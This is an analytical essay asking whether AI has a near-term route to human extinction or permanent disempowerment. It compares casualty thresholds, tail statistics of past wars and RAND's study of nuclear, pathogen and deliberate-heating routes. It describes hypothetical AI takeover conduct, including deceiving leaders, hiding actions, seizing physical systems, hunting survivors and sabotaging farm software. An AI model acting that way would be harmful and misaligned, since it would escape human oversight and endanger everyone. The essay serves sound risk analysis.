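# Whether AI Has a Plausible Near-Term Route to Human Extinction or Permanent Disempowerment

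## What separates a catastrophe from the end of humanity

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility of AI systems causing human extinction, or leaving people alive with humanity's future permanently ruined. Many people agree that someone could use AI to help build a weapon, or that an AI system could do great damage by itself, and that millions might die. But they doubt the rest of the case, and ask by what steps AI could go from killing millions of people to killing everyone.

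People use "catastrophe" for events of such different sizes that the word obscures how far a catastrophe can be from the end of humanity. Lawmakers apply it to events about as deadly as a bad plane crash, and forecasters apply it to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean the loss of the whole human future.

### Extinction, disempowerment and the wider category

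An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. In the 2013 version of his widely cited definition, which the review *Extinction of the human species* repeats, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of what that life could have become. In the October 2026 preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki read the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 account in a similar way, with extinction as one of a larger set of risks to humanity's long-term future.

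Philosophers disagree about the second half of that definition. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares accounts that define it by extinction alone, by lost value (actual or expected), or by lost potential. On an expected-value account, an event could count as existential because it made a terrible future much more likely, even if people later escaped that future. Sienicki and Sienicki are stricter and don't count a low chance of survival as extinction or a low chance of recovery as irreversible collapse. Under Bostrom's wording, a civilization of machines might also qualify as Earth-originating intelligent life. Sienicki and Sienicki address this by assuming that, in the scenarios they assess, the death of the human species would also end the future worth caring about.

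They then separate three endpoints:

- **Human extinction**: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilizational collapse**: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization.
- **Permanent disempowerment**: people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have lost for good any real influence over the course of civilization.

Unlike extinction or permanent disempowerment, a global catastrophe is harm on a world scale from which recovery is possible. It is a form of bounded harm, meaning harm of any size that leaves survivors able to recover and direct their own future. A disaster that killed half of humanity would still be bounded if the other half could rebuild and govern itself.

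Extinction and permanent disempowerment both count as existential, but they need different mechanisms. To cause extinction, something has to reach and kill every person, including people who live far from any city, power grid or government. Extinction is permanent because nobody is left to recover. Disempowerment requires no deaths and doesn't have to reach everyone, since control over the main states, armies and industries might be enough. The hard part is making it permanent. People have overthrown many arrangements that looked stable, so anyone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why people could never overthrow this one.

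A safeguard against one outcome can therefore be useless against the other. For example, a self-reliant community on a remote island is good protection against extinction but does nothing to stop the rest of humanity from losing control of its future.

### The thresholds in numbers

California enacted SB 53, its law on large AI developers, in September 2025. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

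- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's threshold of more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold comes from New York State Senate bill S. 8828, which repealed and replaced the act's original text. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) dates its signing to 27 March 2026, and the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older summaries give a different figure. An early State Senate print of the original bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured,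 or at least $1 billion in damage, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that figure for the act of December 2025. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, analysed by a State Assembly committee, also set a higher threshold of more than 100 people.

These thresholds are sensible for laws about safety plans and incident reports, because regulators want to hear about trouble early, but they have almost no bearing on whether humanity survives. An incident that kills no one can meet them through property damage.

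Researchers on global risk set a much higher threshold. *Extinction of the human species* notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, and gives two thresholds, the loss of 10 million lives or $10 trillion and the loss of 10% of humanity. The second is similar to the one used in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) between June and October 2022. *The Extinction Tournament*, from Astral Codex Ten, explains that a "catastrophe" there meant the death of more than 10% of the population within five years, and "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes.

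For a world population of 8.2 billion, the lines compare as follows.

| Line | Deaths | People left alive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | about 8.2 billion |
| Lower threshold for a global catastrophe | 10 million, or $10 trillion in damage | about 8.19 billion |
| Forecasters' catastrophe | more than 820 million in five years | just under 7.4 billion |
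| 99% mortality | about 8.12 billion | 82 million |
| 99.99% mortality | all but one in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| Forecasters' extinction | more than 99.99994% | fewer than 5,000 |
| Human extinction | everyone | none |

The forecasters' catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity and still be far from extinction, because about 7.4 billion people would survive. To reach the forecasters' extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors, all but about one in every 1.5 million of those people would also have to die. Each extra nine in the death rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten. A process that killed 99.99% of humanity would still have to cut the number of survivors by a factor of about 160 to reach even that threshold.

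The percentages also combine two groups of survivors, those who live through exposure and those who are never exposed. Suppose a disease kills 9,999 of every 10,000 people it infects, but never reaches one person in 10,000. About 820,000 people would survive infection and another 820,000 would never catch it. Making the disease perfectly lethal would eliminate only the first group. Past a certain point, greater lethality makes no difference, and extinction depends on whether a process can reach the people it has missed.

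Astral Codex Ten argues that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive at least the blasts of a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some islands or an uncontacted Amazonian tribe. The tournament's participants gave AI the highest extinction risk of any cause, and the post guesses that this is because AI might deliberately hunt down survivors. If that guess is right, much of the extra risk comes from pursuit after the first disaster, so an argument for that risk must explain who or what would hunt the survivors, with which machines, and why.

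The 5,000 line falls short of literal extinction, so a forecast of "extinction" in that tournament covers a somewhat wider event than the death of every human being. A population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that getting from there to extinction takes further assumptions about biology, the remaining technology and what people might do about it.

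### Where the harm could start

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system that works as they intend, as when a chatbot gives a group competent help in making a weapon. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It does not require consciousness or hatred. A system may act to gain resources or keep running simply because both help it complete some other task, although Sienicki and Sienicki stress that not every capable system must behave this way.

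An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, choosing actions, checking the results and continuing without a person's approval each time. This autonomy matters more for misalignment than for misuse, because a person with harmful aims can supply the planning and persistence that the software lacks. Sienicki and Sienicki add two sources of harm that require neither a malicious person nor an AI that resists human control: careless organizations and competition that pushes developers to deploy systems too early.

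"Near term" means by roughly 2036, about ten years from late 2026. Nobody can confirm within ten years that a loss of control is permanent, so a near-term claim about disempowerment has to be that people could lose control by about 2036, with an argument for why they could not get it back.

A causal mechanism is a series of physical or institutional steps, each specific enough that we can ask what would cause it and what would stop it. "AI becomes much more intelligent than people, and people die out" gives a starting condition and an ending but no steps between them, so it is not a mechanism. A description of a mechanism can leave out the design of a weapon and still specify how many people the weapon would have to reach, who would have to make it, and which defences would have to fail.

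### The chain from a hazard to an existential outcome

Sienicki and Sienicki break the route through catastrophe into seven links. In plain words:

1. An AI system takes part in some hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. Those effects spread on a large scale.
4. People try to stop the process and fail.
5. A civilization-scale catastrophe follows.
6. Survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need.
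7. An existential outcome results.

The order is illustrative, since some steps may happen together and the final outcome may arrive during the catastrophe rather than after it. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assign probabilities to the links or claim to have shown that any real process could run through all seven. The chain is useful for finding gaps in an argument.

Each link needs its own evidence because each depends on different facts. Whether an AI system can break into a computer network depends on its skill and the quality of the defences. Whether the damage spreads depends on how electricity, communications, transport and food supply rely on one another. Recovery depends on people, knowledge and stores in places the attack may not have reached. Even a perfect demonstration of the first link would leave the sixth as uncertain as before. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss a 2010 model by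 Buldyrev and colleagues in which failures cascade between interdependent networks. This supports the third link, at least in the model. Applying it to an actual power grid requires data on that grid's connections and backups, and even a total blackout would not show that everyone would die.

They also put the distinction in terms of probability. Let *C* be a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and *E* the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. Let *Q* be the probability of avoiding all three, given that the catastrophe happens. Then:

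P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

This is an identity and contains no estimate, but it helps show where people disagree. Someone can grant that AI might kill hundreds of millions of people, which bears on P(C), without conceding anything about *Q*. If P(C) were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the first term would be 0.01% with *Q* at 99.9% and 5% with *Q* at 50%. Two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can therefore differ five-hundredfold over this part of the risk because they disagree about what happens to the survivors.

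Doubters are right to ask for an argument at every link in the chain, but they cannot assume that the seven links are independent safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards can fail together when they rely on the same communications or institutions. For example, a communications failure can slow the emergency response, which then prolongs the communications failure. An intelligent opponent that started the process would make this worse, since it could also work to block the response and the recovery. Even if one chain were broken, other routes to the same outcome would remain open.

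Disempowerment can happen without link five, which is why the identity has a second term. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a shorter chain. People transfer important decisions to AI systems and gradually lose their own ability to shape events. The loss becomes permanent when they no longer have a realistic way to take control back. Each transfer may be reasonable at the time, because the system is faster or more reliable than the official it replaces.

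Disempowerment depends on whether people can still challenge a decision, change a system's objectives, or replace it and carry on. Evidence about weapons or death rates is of little help in judging this. An organization may have the legal right and physical access to switch a system off but be unable to do so in practice because it no longer has the staff or equipment to run without it. This is ordinary dependence, which organizations can reduce by keeping trained people and tested fallbacks. It becomes an existential catastrophe only if no such remedy remains anywhere and nobody can create one.

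## What has limited the harm done by tyrants and wars

No war, famine or plague in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. The worst killed between one in 200 and one in four of the people alive at the time, and the survivors rebuilt. Anyone who argues that AI could do much worse has to explain why the things that limited earlier disasters would not limit one caused by AI.

### The worst events on record

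All the figures below are estimates, and the medieval ones are very rough.

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 48–85 million | 2.1–3.7% |
| Mongol conquests, 13th and 14th centuries | 20–60 million | 5–15% |
| Famine of the Great Leap Forward, 1959–61 | 15–55 million | 0.5–1.8% |
| Black Death, 1346–53 | 25–50 million in Europe, North Africa and West Asia; perhaps 100–125 million worldwide | 5–11%; perhaps 21–26% |
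| Influenza pandemic, 1918–20 | 17–100 million | 1–5.5% |

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) is the source of the range for the Second World War. It compiles 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Its middle estimate for the war is 73 million deaths, about 3.2% of the 2.31 billion people then alive. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to rapidly industrialize China and collectivize its farms, led to the famine. The higher figures for the Black Death assume that world population fell from 475 million to between 350 and 375 million.

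The Mongol figures are the hardest to interpret. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, in *How bad could a war get?*, cite an estimate that Genghis Khan's conquests killed 9.5% of the world's people. But Cirillo and Taleb warn that "the Mongol invasions" is historians' label for many separate campaigns, which makes them look like one enormous war. In their own data, the largest conflict by share of world population is China's Three Kingdoms period, at just under 19%, which also lasted for decades. Old Chinese death tolls are also uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763 range from 8 to 36 million, partly because historians relied on tax censuses, and the rebellion may have killed or scattered the officials who conducted them.

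If a disaster today killed 26% of humanity, the highest share in the table, about 6.1 billion people would survive. Births also replace losses. Vasco Grilo points out in *Can a war cause human extinction* that world population rose by 2.2% during the First World War and by almost 5% during the Second. He adds that a war could kill 8 billion people over a hundred years without ending humanity, because people would keep having children. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill people much faster than others are born, and keep doing so until nobody is left.

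### What stopped the killing

**Rulers need subjects to work and soldiers to obey.** A ruler who kills his subjects loses their labour, taxes and military service. When the Mongols invaded Central Asia and Iran in 1219, they brought Chinese siege weapons and drafted local civilians into their forces. Some years later, Mongol courtiers reportedly proposed clearing northern China of its farmers to make pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to Genghis Khan's son Ögedei, talked the court out of it by showing how much tax the farmers could pay.

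A state that depends on its people's work can still do them enormous harm. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials took grain from starving villages to feed the cities and to export, and tens of millions of people may have died before the leadership cut its demands and began importing grain in 1961. But the state lived on what the farmers grew, so it could not have let the famine run until they were all dead.

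People can also stop obeying orders, as German sailors did in 1918 when they refused to put to sea for a last battle and set off a revolution. Machines that could farm, build and fight would weaken this limit.

**Rivals resist.** The Second World War ended because a coalition with more people and more industry defeated Germany and Japan. But resistance limits conquest better than it limits killing. The war was so deadly partly because the two sides could fight each other for six years. Clare and Martin discuss two reasons, proposed by political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky, why such wars might stop growing: public pressure for peace rises as a war draws in more of the population, and governments can manage only so many alliances, armies and fronts at once. Neither explanation fully convinces Clare and Martin, and both assume that people make the decisions.

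A ruler's death doesn't always end a regime, but it gives other people a chance to change course. After Möngke Khan died in 1259, his brother Hulagu took most of the Mongol army out of Syria, and the Mamluks of Egypt defeated the force he left behind. Stalin's successors began releasing more than a million prisoners within weeks of his death in 1953. Mao died in 1976, and by the early 1980s his successors had broken up the collective farms. AI systems do not age, so a regime that relied on them might never face a succession.

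**The short range of weapons once limited how far a war's harm could spread.** Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia. Even in the nineteenth century, a war could ruin one country and barely affect the rest of the world. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, though Clare and Martin stress how uncertain that estimate is. They doubt that any war of that century could have grown large enough to threaten humanity. Missiles and biological weapons have since removed much of this limit, and the smoke from a large nuclear war might cause famine in countries that no missile hit.

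**People are dispersed.** The Black Death never crossed the Atlantic. The influenza of 1918 travelled by steamship and railway to almost every inhabited region, but some communities escaped. The governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost more than a fifth of its people. Distance and quarantine limited the spread of influenza even though the political limits could not, since a virus does not need soldiers and rivals cannot deter it.

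Most conquerors want land, tribute or submission, and they get none of these from a dead population. Mongol commanders, for example, preferred to offer a city the chance to surrender before attacking it. This limit has failed for particular groups. The Nazi government set out to kill every Jew it could reach and murdered about six million, roughly two-thirds of the Jews of Europe. It did this despite a labour shortage, and stopped only because Allied armies destroyed the regime. No government has ever tried to kill all of humanity, including its own people, so the historical record is weak evidence about how far a determined attempt would get.

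### What the sizes of past wars can prove

Some researchers study how the sizes of wars are distributed rather than their causes. War deaths have a heavy tail, which means that most wars are small and a few enormous ones account for most of the dead. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky, in *Power Laws, Scaling, and Fractals*, list the 24 deadliest international and civil wars since 1816. These wars killed about 39 million people in battle, nearly two-thirds of them in the two world wars.

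Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law, a curve on which the chance of a war falls by a constant factor each time its size doubles. If a war has killed at least *m* people, the chance that it kills at least *x* is:

P(at least x, given at least m) = (m / x)^a

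The number *a* is the tail exponent, and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. Clauset's estimate works out at 0.53. (He reports it as 1.53, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.)

If *a* is 0.5, the exponent amounts to a square root, so a war that kills a hundred times as many people is only ten times less likely. The 8.2 billion people alive today are 820 times 10 million, and the square root of 820 is about 28.6. A war that kills at least 10 million people would therefore have a 1 in 28.6 chance, or 3.5%, of killing everyone, which no war has ever done. With Clauset's value of 0.53, the chance is 2.9%.

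The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar calculation in his book *Only the Dead*. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war*, he estimated a 2% chance that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths becomes as devastating to combatants as the First World War. Clare and Martin report that, on his curve, such a war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. At the historical rate of one new war every two years, the chance of an extinction-level war by 2100 is about 1.2%.

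This kind of curve is useful for wars of a size that people have already fought. Clauset uses his curve to estimate a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. But it's a mistake to read the 3% as a chance of extinction.

The formula doesn't cap deaths at the number of people alive. Its 3% is the chance of *at least* 8.2 billion deaths, and nearly all of that comes from wars that kill more people than exist. About a third comes from wars that kill more than 82 billion. Grilo makes the same objection by pointing out that, under a power law, a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion, even though the second is impossible.

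The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data, to a toll almost 500 times that of the largest war in Clauset's set. That war is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, and no other war in the set exceeds 10 million. Clare and Martin reviewed seven works that fit power laws to battle deaths and found tail exponents from 0.35 to 0.74. As the exponent rises across that range, the answer in the worked example falls from nearly 10% to 0.7%. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky found that the largest wars in their full data deviate from the line that fits the rest, so the power law may not hold even for wars of the sizes already seen.

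Other curves fit the same wars about equally well but give very different answers. Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst years of combatant deaths, measured as a share of world population. A power law matched the data almost perfectly and gave an annual extinction risk of 0.0122%. A similar curve, the generalized Pareto, matched slightly better and gave a risk of exactly zero. The median across all the types was about one in 15 trillion a year. Clare replied that his own earlier estimates had been too high, but that a figure this small could not be right in a world with thousands of nuclear warheads and new military technology. He is probably right that the figure is too small, but his reason comes from what weapons can do, which curves fitted to past battle deaths don't capture.

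A mechanism by which wars grow could justify extrapolating beyond the data. Past wars grew because governments drafted more soldiers, built more weapons and opened more fronts, all of which requires people. Clare and Martin mention an objection from Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of the population was dead. By then most of the soldiers and the people who supplied them would be dead too. Clare and Martin answer that modern weapons remove any clear technological cap on the size of a war. But the absence of a clear cap wouldn't show that the killing would continue.

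### Building the population ceiling into the model

Cirillo and Taleb deal with the impossible tolls directly. In their data the tail is so heavy that the average toll of a war looks infinite. As Cirillo later explained in the review *Forecasting* (2020), this infinity is only apparent, because no war can kill more than the whole world population. So they set an upper limit *H*, the number of people alive, and a lower limit *L*, the smallest toll they want to model. They then convert each real toll *Y* into a stretched toll *Z*:

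Z = L − H × log((H − Y) / (H − L))

When a war's real toll, *Y*, is small compared with the whole population, *H*, the stretched toll, *Z*, is almost the same as *Y*. As *Y* approaches *H*, *Z* grows without limit. Cirillo and Taleb fit a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched tolls, which have no upper limit, and then convert the results back to real tolls. The converted tolls are all below *H*, and their average is finite.

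They built the method to estimate that average, and it works well for this. They scale the death toll of every conflict to today's population and look at conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths. The simple average of the recorded tolls is about 18 million. The corrected average is higher, about 37 million, because a short record is likely to have missed the rarest and largest wars. Raising *H* from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the corrected average only to about 40 million.

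Even with the ceiling, the curve is not evidence about extinction. With *H* at 8.2 billion and the worked example's exponent of 0.5, the ceiling lowers the chance that a war with at least 10 million deaths kills at least 99% of humanity from 3.5% to about 1.6%. The chance that such a war leaves fewer than 5,000 survivors is about 0.9%, and the chance that it kills everyone is zero.

The 0.9% makes no physical sense. After a war had killed 99% of humanity, someone would still have to find and kill almost all of the survivors. The formula implies that this would happen more than half the time. This result comes from the logarithm, which Cirillo and Taleb chose for mathematical convenience, and not from any facts about where people live or who would hunt them. The zero is just as uninformative, since the formula would give the same result for any weapon.

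Clauset calculated that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, but in Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* he says that nobody should use this number as a prediction. He also notes that the pattern of the last 200 years cannot have held throughout human history, because if it had, there would probably have been a war that size already. The rules that govern the size of wars must have changed at some point, and they could change again.

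### What AI would have to change

People fought every war in these data under most or all of the limits described above. The numbers are therefore not evidence either way about the risk in a world where AI has removed some of those limits. Grilo puts the annual chance of extinction by war at one in 15 trillion, but he agrees that a similarly tiny figure for AI would make no sense, and he treats AI as a separate question.

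The most important barriers to extinction are the limited reach of weapons, the dispersal of people and the absence of anyone who wants everybody dead. Permanent disempowerment could happen even with all three in place. It requires a ruler, human or machine, who no longer depends on people, whom no rival can defeat, and whose rule would not end with anyone's death. An AI system that still needed people to run its power stations would be limited by that dependence, much as a tyrant is.

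| Limit | How it held in the past | What AI would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need workers and soldiers | Killing subjects destroyed taxes, food supplies and armies; soldiers could refuse orders | Machines do the essential work and the fighting, and do not refuse |
| Rivals resist | Other states formed coalitions and fought back | One side gains a lead that no coalition can match, or disables its rivals before they can respond |
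| Rulers die | Successors could change policy or lose control | A system that does not age holds power, keeps its aims and survives attempts to replace it |
| Weapons reach only so far | Most of the world lay outside any one war | AI helps to create or deliver something that is lethal on every continent |
| People are dispersed | Distance and quarantine protected some communities | Something finds and kills the people the first attack missed, or makes their surroundings unlivable |
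| The aim was conquest or obedience | Conquerors wanted living subjects | A person or AI system with enough power wants everyone dead, or pursues another goal without regard for whether people survive |

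## Nuclear war, deliberate heating and the collapse of food supply

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines how an AI system could kill every human being. All three worked with the RAND Corporation, an American research organization best known for its Cold War studies of nuclear strategy. As Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, their initial hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

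### RAND's search for a counterexample

One convincing scenario would refute that hypothesis, so the team looked for one involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens or a deliberately overheated climate. For each, they asked whether an AI system trying to kill everyone could succeed, and they left aside whether any system would try. They counted only human extinction, so a scenario in which society collapsed and billions died did not qualify.

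Under this strict standard, the team had to ask what would happen to the last survivors. But a search like this can refute the hypothesis, not confirm it. The team's three members examined three familiar threats and could have missed another.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND researchers' conclusions. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but they could not rule out extinction through pathogens. They called deliberate heating "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they could not see clearly what AI would contribute to it.

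They also concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to have human extinction as its objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions for long enough.
4. It would have to keep running without people, because killing the last survivors would take more work after society had collapsed.

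Vermeer writes that a system lacking any of the four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The list applies to an AI system that starts killing while people still run the world, so the Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a system already in control would not need to hurry.

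### Nuclear war

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The RAND team considered several ways AI might lead to their use. A government might give AI a role in its nuclear decisions. An AI system might deceive leaders with propaganda that makes a strike seem necessary or with falsified technical data. If safeguards became weak enough, it might also break into the systems that control the weapons. Any of these could start a war, but whether it killed everyone would depend mainly on how many warheads exist, what they set on fire and where people live.

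The explosions themselves would kill a small part of humanity. Climate scientists modelled an attack on cities in seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China, using 4,400 warheads, each with the force of 100,000 tonnes of TNT. They estimated about 360 million direct deaths.

Most of the deaths would come later, from hunger. A large enough city fire can carry soot above the rain clouds. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, soot at that height takes years to come back down. Meanwhile it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. In the resulting nuclear winter, the land cools, rainfall drops and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

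The same modellers linked climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would go hungry after wars of different sizes. The first five rows below cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war between Russia and the United States and its allies.

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Warheads | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
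| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war modelled, calories from the world's main crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fishing cannot fill the gap, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat. The model uses the 2010 population of the countries studied, 6.7 billion. Subtracting the direct deaths and the people without food leaves about 1 billion alive.

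Some of the modellers' assumptions make the toll too high. They assume that countries stop trading food, and they leave out changes that farmers could make, such as switching to crops that tolerate cold. But they also make the toll too low by assuming that each country feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 calories a day and gives the rest nothing. No real government could ration so precisely, and the bombed countries would also have lost many of the roads, ports and power stations that food supply depends on.

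After the largest war, most countries would lose more than three-quarters of their people by the end of the second year. Australia would do much better, because wheat would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and in the model its wheat harvests fall only slightly or even rise. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both would probably have to cope with many refugees.

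These estimates depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, did no modelling of its own and did not cover radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the first explosion to famine. The least is known about how modern cities burn and how people would respond.

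Two studies that the National Academies committee describes show how large the disagreement is. In 2007 Toon and colleagues considered wars in which two countries are each hit by 50 bombs of about the size used on Hiroshima. They estimated that 50 explosions in one country would produce between 0.85 million tonnes of soot, for Israel, and 5.2 million, for China, because they assumed that target areas with more people have more material to burn. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires from a similar war, using the amount of fuel in a typical American suburb. In their simulation, only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, roughly the height at which weather stops, and the effect on the climate was too small to distinguish from normal variation.

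But when Reisner and colleagues simulated 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, they found cooling of up to 2°C. Another group had found 1.25°C for the same amount. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and much less about what it does once there.

The largest war in the table is also bigger than most planners expect. The National Academies committee suggests that a large nuclear war would involve about 2,000 warheads, with countries probably using about half their arsenals. An AI system trying to kill everyone would have no reason to hold weapons back, so the largest war is the right one for testing whether extinction is possible.

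Vermeer expects survivors even if an AI system launched every warhead in the world. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the attacker aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* argues the opposite by comparison with the dinosaurs, predicting a mass extinction in which most humans and large animals starve. But the death of most humans is compatible with RAND's view that some would survive. If 1 billion people lived through the famine, something else would have to kill all but one in 200,000 of them to reach 5,000, the threshold some forecasters use for extinction.

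The dispute over soot is therefore about whether a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people or more than 5 billion. Neither toll is close to the whole human population. The strongest reason for caution is that the famine estimates leave out other effects of the war. The National Academies committee lists ozone damage and a possible long-lasting ice age among the effects that scientists understand poorly, and fallout would add to the deaths. Any of these could make the toll much higher, though nobody has shown how they would kill the people in the least affected parts of the southern hemisphere.

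AI changes this picture less than it might seem. A capable system might start a war that people would have avoided, but it would be using the same warheads against the same cities. It might also choose targets that burn better, but RAND's estimate already allows for the worst choice of targets. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance that nuclear weapons alone directly cause extinction by 2100 well below 0.1%. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the physical evidence.

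### Deliberate heating

Vermeer does not think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, even if AI sped it up. People would move to places that were still habitable, as far as the poles if necessary. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take something much more powerful than carbon dioxide.

Industry can make such gases in large quantities, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes would be enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The world makes more plastic than that every year.

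Deliberate heating would reach people whom distance protects from nuclear war. A warhead destroys one area, while a long-lived greenhouse gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and warms even remote islands. People could shelter for a while in cooled or underground buildings, but they would need power, food and spare parts for as long as the heat lasted.

The heating scenario also weakens RAND's claim that an AI system would need all four capabilities. In The Sociable's summary, the minimum requirements for this route are large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction, but not survival without people. Once enough gas was in the air, the planet would keep heating up even if the AI system stopped working. The system might still need to keep running to stop people from finding a remedy, or to kill those in shelters.

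Concealment is the biggest obstacle. If "a few hundred megatons" means 300, a ten-year programme would have to produce 30 million tonnes a year, or about 80,000 tonnes a day. The programme would need factories, raw materials, electricity, transport and thousands of workers, and would have to look like something else to inspectors, tax officials, suppliers and foreign intelligence agencies.

Scientists also measure industrial gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The extra emissions had gone on for about five years before the 2018 report, so monitoring can be slow. But the programme described above would produce more than 2,000 times as much each year. That would be very hard to miss, and governments could close the plants, or bomb them if necessary.

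Deliberate heating would also be difficult to complete within ten years. Somebody would have to build the factories, make the gas and release it, and the oceans would then slow the warming by absorbing a great deal of heat. Extinction by this route before about 2036 therefore looks very unlikely. An AI system could more plausibly release enough gas by then to make extinction hard to prevent, with most of the deaths coming later.

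Deliberate heating is the best physical candidate for extinction among the scenarios here, but it is unlikely to be the first step in an AI's rise to power. A system that could secretly run an industry of that size would already have deep control over companies and governments, and the important question would be how it got that control. Independent climate modellers also need to check RAND's estimate of the amount of gas required, which would depend on the gases used and on how the climate responded to heating far outside the usual range.

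### Farms, power and failing software

People could also starve without any change in the climate if the machines that grow and process food stopped working. The economics blogger Noah Smith describes this danger in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026). Almost every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it fairly soon. An AI system could then disable the machines with a malicious update, or hack them and erase their programs. Smith thinks the whole human population would begin to starve within a few weeks, and civilization would fall soon afterwards.

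The scenario depends on people being unable to repair the damage. Smith worries that people will forget how to write software once AI does it for them, so in ten years there may be too few human programmers to get the machines working again. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who wrote the code by hand.

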